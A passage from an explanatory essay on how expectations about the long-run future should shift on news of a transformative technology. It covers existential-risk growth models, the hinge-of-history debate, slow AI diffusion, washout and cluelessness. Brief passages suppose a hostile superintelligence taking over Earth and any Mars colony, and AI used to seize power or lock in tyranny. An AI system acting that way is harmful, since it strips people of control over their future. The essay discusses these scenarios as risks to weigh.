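where C is actual consumption, δ̄ is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to sacrifice. New technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. A planner chooses x over time to maximise expected wellbeing, and cares less about later years than earlier ones. While society is poor, extra consumption matters a great deal and the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises. Once society is rich, extra consumption adds little and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call a rise and fall of this shape a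 Kuznets curve, and some of them find one for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the logic of Aschenbrenner's earlier version in plain words: faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still be worth it, because there are fewer dangerous years.

Survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires β to be greater than α, which means people can always reduce the hazard by holding their consumption steady and spending all their new capacity on safety. The value of extra consumption must also fall fast enough that wellbeing has an upper limit. This limit leads the planner to spend heavily on safety, whereas a similar limit often led Growiec and Prettner's planner to turn down transformative AI.

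They simulate the model with a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The hazard starts to fall around the middle of this century, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This leap is the model's nearest equivalent to Ruth learning that a general advance in technology will come ten years sooner than she expected, so her news is only slightly good.

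### When faster progress adds to the danger

The result depends on most of the risk being state risk. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, the effect of going faster becomes ambiguous. If each new technology carries its own fixed risk, like a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, developing the same technologies faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping avoids the risks of later technologies. If developing several technologies at once makes each more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk.

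In the model, a good policy response makes it more likely that speed helps, partly because a single safety measure can cover any number of simultaneous experiments. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics, but too generous for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. But a positive rate could still be lower than the current one, so the finding is a better argument against stopping growth permanently than against slowing it down.

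Uneven progress is a more serious problem. In an example from the 2024 version, the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x now stands for safety policies and tools that improve on a fixed timetable, with x = 1/(1 + t)² at time t. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because safety does not speed up with technology.

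An intelligence explosion could produce this kind of imbalance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while the AI total is small, but once it rivals the human total, research as a whole speeds up enormously.

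MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If people and institutions keep their old pace, speeding up technology is like slowing down the people and institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they think AI advisers might help people decide faster and better. But the benefit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner find depends on safety policy keeping up.

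It also depends on governments wanting to keep up. Growiec and Prettner warn that the Kuznets curve may never turn down if countries fail to coordinate, or if the values of AI systems become fixed before people recognise the danger. An online commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous weapons however rich a society becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

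### A much larger future

T could also make later centuries worth far more than this one, which simply counting centuries would miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to lead to an industrial explosion, which would make resources beyond Earth valuable and set off races to claim them. They also expect AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. Other stars offer vastly more energy and material than one planet, and people could copy digital minds as fast as they could build hardware. If such minds can have good lives, a civilisation spread across many star systems could contain far more good lives than Earth could.

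MacAskill and Moorhouse list space and digital minds among the "grand challenges" that would arrive in quick succession, because early decisions about who owns space and what rights digital beings have could be hard to reverse. They argue that the outcome depends on more than whether people can align AI with human goals, since someone who solved that problem could still use AI to seize power or write the wrong rules for digital beings.

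Thorstad's formulas for growing value show that the result depends heavily on how much later centuries are worth. Suppose value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one and the hundredth a hundred times as much. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the future is then worth 9,900 present centuries. If T brings a 20% risk this century and 0.01% per century afterwards, the future is worth 80 million present centuries. T is then good news whenever q is above about 0.012%, or one in 8,000.

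Settlers who spread in all directions at a steady speed would fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value also grew with the cube of time, q would need to be only about one in 80 million. Thorstad urges caution about this assumption because demographers project a shrinking population and a civilisation growing this way would have to expand aggressively for many centuries.

### Thorstad's objection

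All of these figures depend on the risk eventually falling. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported, and that without it, high risk makes the future short. If the risk stays at 20% per century, even a future in which each century is worth more than the last, as in the first growth example, is worth only 20 times as much as the present century.

He uses this to question the value of reducing risk. In the simple model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries, but the same cut is worth less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries. Similarly, a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but who will have a long life ahead if she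 survives, should do a great deal to improve her odds. If that daily risk lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

Thorstad considers three reasons why the risk might fall, and finds each too weak to support a fall as large as the optimist needs. In the 8,000-century example, the risk falls by a factor of 2,000.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad argues that greater unity could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to the government of a country with 5% of the world's people, because a government that began to act for everyone would care about twenty times as many people. The gain would be smaller for China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people.

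Other writers think settling space would make humanity safer, because one disaster is unlikely to strike two planets. A second planet would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord thinks these are a tiny part of the danger. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would have little trouble taking over a colony on Mars, and people who released a plague could send it there too. Colonies light-years apart might have time to prepare, but civilisation will not have them for many millennia.

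Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he criticises an earlier version in which consumption creates the danger, because pessimists worry mainly about technology. He adds that countries tend to leave spending on global safety to one another, and that safety technologies can be dangerous too. For example, technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and Ord thinks this risk is a reason not to develop the technology.

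Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, correctly, that their newer model avoids the criticism about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The asteroid example is still a problem, since the model assumes that people can always use their extra capacity to make themselves safer. If they have no effective way to protect themselves against some technologies, the hazard curve need not turn down. They also observe that if the hazard is high now, a long future is possible only if the time of perils is temporary. That is true, but it doesn't make the time of perils more likely to be temporary.

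A better reply is that Thorstad does not examine the most relevant possibility, which is that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. He mentions this in a footnote but says that the question is too large for his paper. If T is advanced AI, such an authority may be the optimist's best explanation of how the risk could fall 2,000-fold. But it is also the permanent tyranny that many pessimists fear, and 8,000 centuries of misery are much worse than 4. If half of these safe futures were as bad as the others were good, together they would add nothing to the expected value.

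The optimist can also accept that each argument for a time of perils is weak. Thorstad shows that the arguments are inconclusive, but this falls far short of showing that q is below 1.2%. This reply is strong if the danger would last only a century and then almost vanish, but it fails if the danger would last ten centuries and drop only to 0.1%, because q would then have to be 89%.

### Relying on a small chance

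Suppose Ruth puts q, the chance that the risk falls, at 2%, and again assumes that it would fall to 0.01% per century after a single dangerous century. T raises the expected number of further centuries from 99 to about 164. But civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 69 more centuries without T, and less than an even chance of lasting four more with it. About 98% of the expected centuries with T come from that 2% chance. Someone who goes by expected value should welcome the news, even though it makes an early end much more likely.

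Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for giving too much weight to tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. The charge is weak against a probability of 1% or 2%, because people sensibly insure their houses against fires less likely than that. It is much stronger when value grows with the cube of time and the conclusion depends on a one-in-80-million chance. Nobody can reliably tell such a probability from one ten times smaller, yet the difference would turn good news into bad. If there is any chance that civilisation lasts for ever, the expected number of centuries is infinite and expected values can no longer be compared, which is one argument that no definite revision is justified.

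Ruth would not need to rely on tiny probabilities if she had good reason to think that T would probably bring lasting safety soon and that the centuries that followed would be worth living in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect rich societies to spend more on safety, but their model does not show that this spending would be enough to control a technology like T.

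## The view that the news should change little

Some people doubt that any one invention will move a great deal of probability between the rows of Ruth's table, though pessimists and optimists both expect T to do so. Railways, electricity and the internet each changed daily life, but none has visibly determined how the far future will go.

Let h be the probability that T is decisive, meaning that the numbers in Ruth's table are right. Suppose that if T is not decisive, the long-run future is worth 12.4 points whether or not T arrives. With a 50% prior for T, the news that it will arrive is then worth h × 8.55 points, which is about 0.86 points if h is 10% and less than 0.09 if h is 1%. Sceptics argue that h should start very small and that Ruth has seen no evidence strong enough to raise it much.

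### The hinge of history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argues that people alive today probably are not. Derek Parfit, also a philosopher, had written in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit thought that humanity would survive this period, its most dangerous and decisive, if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. The views MacAskill disputes include the time of perils hypothesis and the idea that superhuman AI will let whoever controls it fix their values for ever, an extreme form of lock-in. If AI did this, a few decades would settle almost everything about a civilisation that might last billions of years.

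MacAskill measures a time's influence by the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He defines the hinge claim as the claim that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, those alive today are among the most influential. His prior treats him as equally likely to be any of those people. Similarly, someone who knew only that she lived in Scotland would put her chance of being one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

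In a 2019 draft, which Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, quotes, MacAskill counted centuries instead of people. Stars will go on forming for about a trillion years, and he supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That gives at least a million expected centuries, so he put the prior for this century being the most influential at 1 in a million, or odds of 1 to 999,999. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so reaching it would take a Bayes factor of

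999,999 / 9 ≈ 111,000

Very little evidence is that strong. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Eleven independent findings, each as strong as the trial, would together be strong enough. But the arguments about superintelligence and extinction are informal and share many assumptions, and few outsiders had examined them closely when he wrote.

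Evidence often overcomes a tiny prior. If a dealer turns over a shuffled pack card by card, the chance of that exact order was about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone watching rightly believes it at once. MacAskill raises this example himself and compares it with a pack that comes out in perfect order, suit by suit, where the best explanation is that nobody shuffled it. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should likewise consider the more ordinary explanation that they have reasoned badly. As early as the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

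The rate of false alarms therefore limits how far Ruth can update. If people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would have equally persuasive arguments that they were living at the hinge, the arguments' persuasiveness has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which could raise a prior of 1 in a million only to about 1 in 10,000. To update further, she would have to find something in the arguments themselves that false alarms usually lack.

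MacAskill's other argument is inductive and does not depend on a low prior. A well-educated European in 1600 could do nothing about asteroids, believed that witches could summon storms, and thought slavery natural. Money spent in 1600 would have done less good than money passed on to the present. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of money spent in 1920 or 1970. He expects scientific and moral knowledge to keep growing, so he expects later people to be more influential than anyone today.

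Mogensen replies that this argument mainly compares the present with earlier times. It therefore relies on the present being the most influential time so far, which MacAskill's own way of setting priors makes very unlikely. Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending.

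For Ruth, influence may be the wrong thing to measure. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill separates how much of the future is decided in a period from how much good extra resources could do in it. Wiblin gives the example of a world that is certain to let a random number generator decide its future. Nobody there can influence the result, even though nearly everything depends on it.

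T also doesn't need to be the most important event in history to justify a large revision. If ten technologies over the coming millennia each determine a tenth of what happens, the arrival of one of them could still be enough. MacAskill answers a similar point by saying that altruists should save their money for the most influential time. That matters to someone deciding when to spend, but Ruth is only forming an expectation.

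### How low the prior should be

MacAskill's million centuries is an average over very different futures. Mogensen points out that the prior should be the expected value of 1 divided by the number of centuries, E(1/N), not 1 divided by the expected number, 1/E(N). Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 99.99% chance that civilisation lasts 1,000 more centuries and a 0.01% chance that it lasts 10 billion. The expected number is about a million, but this century's chance of being the most influential of those remaining is about 1 in 1,000, because Ruth is almost certain that only 1,000 remain.

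In the interview, MacAskill admits he is not comfortable with how his prior handles extinction. He says he wants to consider only worlds where the future will be vast if people succeed, since his choices matter most there. Ruth cannot ignore short futures, because T might cause one.

Ord responded to the 2019 draft with a prior that favours early centuries. As MacAskill describes it, Ord treats the hinge as an event that could happen in any century and has not happened yet. His method resembles the rule of succession that Ruth applied to the urn of inventions, except that Ord starts with half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. After 1,000 centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 0.5 / 1,001, or about 1 in 2,000. If he counts people instead of centuries, the chance is about 5%, because slightly more than 5% of everyone who has ever lived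 is alive now.

MacAskill objects that the answer depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the first living things. Someone who adopted Ord's prior at the beginning would also have been about 98% sure that the hinge would come within the first 1,000 centuries, which are now in the past.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to favour early centuries that does not depend on an unusual prior. Suppose each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation or locking in its values. The century a million years from now can be decisive only if no earlier one was, so it is about 20,000 times less likely to be decisive than this one.

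MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, and the world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. Even 2% growth for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. In the interview he says that such considerations raise his probability that this is the most influential time to between 0.1% and 1%. He has since become less sceptical. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, interviewed him again about five years later and described his earlier position as "wrong(ish)".

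In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky estimates a 15–30% chance that this century is, on some definition, the most important. He once found the argument from priors persuasive. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, an average century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. But he then considers when humanity might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance of this happening in the next 10,000 years, each of those 100 centuries has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. To reach 15–30% from there, he would still need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, which is demanding but no longer absurd.

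| How the prior is set | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 100 trillion equally likely people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| MacAskill, a million equally likely centuries | 1 in 1 million | 111,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 222 |
| Karnofsky, launch of a galactic civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | 2.1 |

Karnofsky also distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably convince people in the most important century that they lived in some other one. Those people may not have very strong evidence when they need it. Greg Lewis, another commenter on MacAskill's draft, argued that this is a good reason to take precautions even if the probability of living in such a century is low. It is a weaker reason to raise the probability itself. Similarly, a sensitive smoke alarm can be worth having even if people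 should expect most of its alarms to be false.

### Centuries, inventions and growth modes

These priors differ so much because each depends on a *reference class*, the set of cases treated as comparable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), uses a class that gives a much higher prior for a large change. He divides two million years of economic history into three modes of growth, which are hunting, farming and industry. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

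Two million years is 20,000 centuries with two shifts between modes, so a randomly chosen century has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a shift. But both shifts happened in roughly the last 100 centuries, a rate of 1 in 50 for that period. Ruth could also measure time by economic growth. A factor of a few hundred is about eight doublings, which take 160 years at 3.5% a year. By that measure, another shift in the next century or two would not be surprising.

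If Ruth counts inventions instead, she has many thousands of cases, and hardly any of them changed how fast the world economy grows. But she already knows that T is, by definition, more like farming and industry than like a typical invention.

Hanson's class is still weak evidence, because it contains only two shifts and estimates of prehistoric output are rough. Karnofsky notes an open debate about whether growth really accelerated throughout history or merely differed between a few long periods. It is also too early to say whether farming or industry fixed the long-run future, since that future hasn't happened yet and the steam engine is only about three centuries old. The same problem weakens the sceptic's list of railways, electricity and the internet, since nobody can yet know that their effects on the far future will be small.

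### Claims that a transformation is inevitable

Some people have treated a technological transformation as certain. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call them "strong transformationalists" and trace their reasoning back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a law of accelerating progress. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

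In a more careful version, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a steeper successor replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge added a social mechanism in 1993, arguing that having superintelligent machines would be such a great advantage that people would do anything to build them first.

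Adams's prediction failed, which should make people wary of extending a curve without knowing what drives it. Kurzweil's version has the same weakness, because past successors do not guarantee another one. Fisher and Severini contrast these claims with Bostrom's more modest position that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. They add that belief in a coming transformation can help bring it about, because it gives companies and governments a reason to race for the first-mover advantage.

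This is a good argument against certainty that T will arrive, but a much weaker argument that T would matter little, and Ruth has already learned that T is coming. Someone who had thought T inevitable learns nothing new when it arrives, so in that narrow sense the strongest believers in a transformation should change their expectations least.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more moderate forecast in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric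 motor brought little benefit until owners rearranged their buildings and the work done in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's largest economic and social effects will also take decades, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI. Later in 2025, they explained in a guide to the essay that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

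Rapid gains on tests of AI ability are weak evidence against this forecast, because such tests mostly measure methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption. The number of AI users is better evidence, but it doesn't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a hospital that lets software choose treatments. If organisations quickly handed important decisions to AI with little human checking, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

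AI research is the most important test of this view, because a laboratory can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise. If the resulting research sped up progress everywhere, the world could look more like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, with a century of progress in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if laboratories were still slowed by lengthy experiments, scarce equipment or the need for human judgement.

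### Slow arrival and fading effects

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, T could still determine the long-run future. In the optimist's main example, civilisation could expect 800,000 more years if T brought lasting safety. A forty-year delay in T's benefits would take up about 0.005% of that time. The delay matters much more if it changes the risk of catastrophe, either by giving people time to prepare or by leaving them exposed to older dangers for longer.

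Some people make a separate argument that T's long-run effects will "wash out". Even if T arrived overnight, it might leave no trace after a few thousand years, as rival powers copy it, institutions collapse and later generations change their values. MacAskill discusses this objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and notes that people often make an exception for extinction, whose effects can last for an extremely long time.

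Suppose T makes the next century 10% better than it would have been, and the benefit halves every ten centuries. The total gain is about 1.5 times the value of one ordinary century. If the 10% improvement instead lasted for all 8,000 centuries, it would be worth 800 ordinary centuries. A 0.2% chance that the improvement is permanent would therefore add more to Ruth's expectation than the fading benefit does, so she can ignore the possibility of permanence only if she is almost certain that T's effects will fade.

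The exception for extinction is an even bigger problem for the view that the news should change little. In Ruth's table, T doubles the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Without T, the futures that avoid catastrophe are worth 13.8 points on average. If T has no other lasting effects, the future with T is worth 0.8 × 13.8 = 11.0 points, compared with 12.4 without it. T then lowers the value of the future by 1.4 points instead of raising it by 17.1. The revision is much smaller, but it is now downward, so a sceptic about lasting effects becomes slightly more pessimistic on hearing the news.

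MacAskill thinks several developments could make other effects last as well. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, which summarises his paper, he lists institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. An immortal ruler, for example, could preserve his values without relying, as past kings had to, on heirs who might disagree with him. MacAskill thinks such mechanisms are fairly likely to appear within the lifetimes of people now alive, though he is not very confident that they will. These are reasons to doubt that T's effects would fade as the effects of earlier technologies may have.

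In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers an infinite future in which an act has an endless stream of randomly good and bad consequences. The running total never settles, so any difference the act made at the start becomes irrelevant to comparing it with the alternatives. This happens even if the later consequences are as large as the early ones. In a finite future, random consequences that are equally likely to be good or bad cancel out in expectation and leave the initial difference intact. To count T's lasting effects for or against it, Ruth needs a reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse.

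## The view that no definite revision is justified

Ruth has many reasons to expect lasting effects from T. It might end older dangers and let civilisation spread to other stars, or it might lead to ruin or to a tyranny that nobody can remove. But she may have no sound way to weigh these reasons against each other. If so, she has no basis for raising her expectations, lowering them, or leaving them exactly where they were.

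Philosophers use *cluelessness* to mean having no adequate basis for saying whether the long-run effects of something are good or bad on balance.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Even trivial acts have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which child they conceive. That child's life changes other lives, so the effects multiply over the generations. They are also very unlikely to cancel out. If each of a million independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is typically hundreds of units away from zero.

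In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story that a boy named Johann Kühberger once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger could not have known what would follow, and the story gives nobody a reason to let children drown. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping her and walking on.

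This reasoning uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Many philosophers reject the principle because its answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities. If a friend is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives a 50% chance of a red cover, while dividing them into ten colours gives 10%. Greaves replies that the principle can fail in general and still be right when the possibilities are exact mirror images of each other.

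Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when someone has some reasons to think one act will tend to have better long-run effects and other reasons to think the alternative will, and cannot see how to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimates count the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving children also affects population size. Some studies find that parents respond by having fewer children, and others that the response is too small to offset the lives saved. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on the environment. Mogensen adds that a tiny change in the risk of human extinction, in either direction, could matter more than everything in the usual estimates.

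Ruth's reasons about T are not symmetrical either. The argument that T could make civilisation safe depends on how much rich societies will spend on protection, while the argument that T could entrench a tyrant depends on whether rulers will still need willing soldiers. As Greaves says of such cases, no plausible principle requires us to be equally confident in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

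### A range of probabilities

A single probability may be the wrong way to represent ignorance like Ruth's. The philosopher John Norton has complained that ordinary probabilities cannot distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence either way. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, answers with *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs by the set of all probability assignments that the evidence leaves open.

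Suppose Ruth accepts most of her original table but cannot settle how likely the vast bad future is if T arrives. She thinks any figure from 5% to 20% is reasonable, and any probability the vast bad future loses goes to the vast good one. The future without T is still worth 12.4.

| Chance of the vast bad future with T | Value of the future with T | News value of T at a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.5 | +8.55 |
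| 10% | 19.5 | +3.55 |
| 13.55% | 12.4 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.5 | −6.45 |

The news is good on some of Ruth's admissible probabilities and bad on others. Her expectation was between 5.95 and 20.95 before the news, and is between −0.5 and 29.5 after it. The range has doubled in width, but she cannot say that her expectation has gone up or that it has gone down.

This view is not the same as thinking that T makes no difference. If Ruth considered the futures with and without T exactly equal in value, learning that T would also cure a disease, and so add one point, would make the news good. In the example, even with the extra point, the news is still good on some probabilities and bad on others.

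Mogensen combines imprecise probabilities with the *maximality rule*, which says that someone should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible assignment of probabilities. He concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer a charity that distributes bednets to one that grants wishes to sick children. He expects the same problem to affect work on preventing extinction, because nobody can observe whether it succeeds over the long periods involved.

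He defends the rule only as one that nobody can rule out, and he suspects that the usual rankings of charities are correct, though he does not know how to defend them. He also admits that he cannot prove that a reasonable person's range must be wide enough to produce cluelessness. In Ruth's case, the dispute is about whether her range should extend past 13.55%.

### Possibilities she had never considered

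A range of probabilities still covers only the outcomes that Ruth can list. Bayes' rule revises the probability of a claim by multiplying its prior odds, and a possibility she has never conceived of has no prior odds to multiply. If she treats the missing prior as zero, the probability stays at zero whatever she learns. She therefore needs a different rule for *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider such a possibility for the first time.

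The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should give up probability in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose Ruth had thought of only three outcomes of T: catastrophe at 20%, modest survival at 50%, and the vast good future at 30%. On her scale, that future was worth 35. She then hears for the first time that a ruler might use T to impose a permanent tyranny, worth −100, and gives this a probability of 10%. The old outcomes shrink to 18%, 45% and 27%, keeping their ratios of 2:5:3, and the expected value falls to

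0.45 × 10 + 0.27 × 100 + 0.10 × (−100) = 21.5

Whether T is good news depends on how much probability Ruth gives the new outcome, which the rule does not specify. At 5%, the future with T is worth 28.25, and at 20% it is worth 8. If the future without T is still worth 12.4, T becomes bad news once that probability exceeds about 17%.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities need not stay the same when someone becomes aware of a new one. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who said she was working late, go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for him, which had not occurred to him. The party would explain what he saw, so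 an affair should now seem less likely relative to warm friendship, although he had already considered both.

In another of their examples, someone wonders whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. She realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult, and thinks the cinema's owner would choose something easy. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. The ratio between the probabilities she gives the two genres has changed, even though she has only divided the old possibilities more finely.

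Ruth could easily be in a similar position. Her hopes for the vast good future may have rested on evidence that machines would obey their owners. Once she sees that obedient machines could also serve a tyrant, the same evidence also counts as evidence for tyranny, so the vast good future should lose more than its proportional share of probability. If the whole 10% comes from the vast good future, the future with T is worth 15 instead of 21.5.

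A cautious person might leave room for surprises by adding "something else" to the list. Steele and Stefánsson discuss such catch-alls in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) and observe that people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A chemist testing unfamiliar compounds should set aside more probability for surprises than one repeating a classroom experiment. But discovering what the catch-all contains divides an old possibility more finely, and the cinema example shows that this can change the ratios too. Ruth would also need to assign a value to "something else" before she could calculate an expected value. If she gives it a 10% probability and has no idea whether it is as good as the vast good future or as bad as the tyranny, her total is uncertain by 20 points, or by more if its value could lie beyond the ends of her scale.

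Awareness growth is less common than one might expect. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, so when physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, his readers could already give such bombs some probability and treat the discovery as ordinary evidence. A person who first heard of nuclear energy from a newspaper in August 1945 had no such prior. Similarly, most people who now read that superintelligence may be close have met the idea in fiction, so they can use Bayes' rule to update on the news. They are much less likely to have thought about what superintelligence might lead to, such as a dispute over the voting rights of a trillion copied minds. New possibilities are therefore more likely to change the rows of Ruth's table than the probability that T will arrive.

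### Unawareness and the far future

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, applies this problem to almost any attempt to improve the world as a whole. Someone who prefers one act to another because of all its consequences needs grounds for thinking those consequences are better in expectation. A best guess provides such grounds only if it tends to track the truth. People are unaware of so many possible consequences, and understand others so coarsely, that they have no reason to expect their best guesses about the total to do so. DiGiovanni concludes that people should not act on those guesses when choosing for the sake of everyone who will ever live.

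A policy that slightly speeds up economic growth might make later generations more patient and cooperative, or it might worsen climate change. A person who weighs only these two effects may reach a verdict, but thousands of effects she has not thought of could reverse it. A transformative technology has more unfamiliar consequences than a growth policy, so the argument applies to it more strongly.

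The weakest step concerns how much ignorance is too much. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, objects that nobody can say at what point understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that there is some difficulty in locating that point but thinks that choices about the good of everyone are well past it. This is less clear in Ruth's case, because she can foresee one possible consequence of T without a detailed forecast. If T kills everyone, there will be no people a thousand years later, though she knows much less about what survivors would do with their future.

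### Ending the forecast at the transformation

Someone who doubts all forecasts of the far future could leave it out of their calculations. Clancy (2024) does this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is worth its dangers. Clancy assumes a chance of about 2% each year that something, such as advanced AI, transforms the world so thoroughly that forecasts based on the past stop working, and excludes all effects after that point. An effect 34 years away therefore has about half the weight of one today, an effect a century away has 13%, and an effect three centuries away has about 0.2%.

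The cut-off makes a difficult question manageable. In Clancy's preferred version, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The main danger in the model is that better biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. If civilisation is certain to survive, the benefits of science outweigh this danger unless it raises the yearly death rate by more than roughly 0.15 percentage points. Clancy's evidence on this danger comes from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were subject experts. Their forecasts were well below that threshold.

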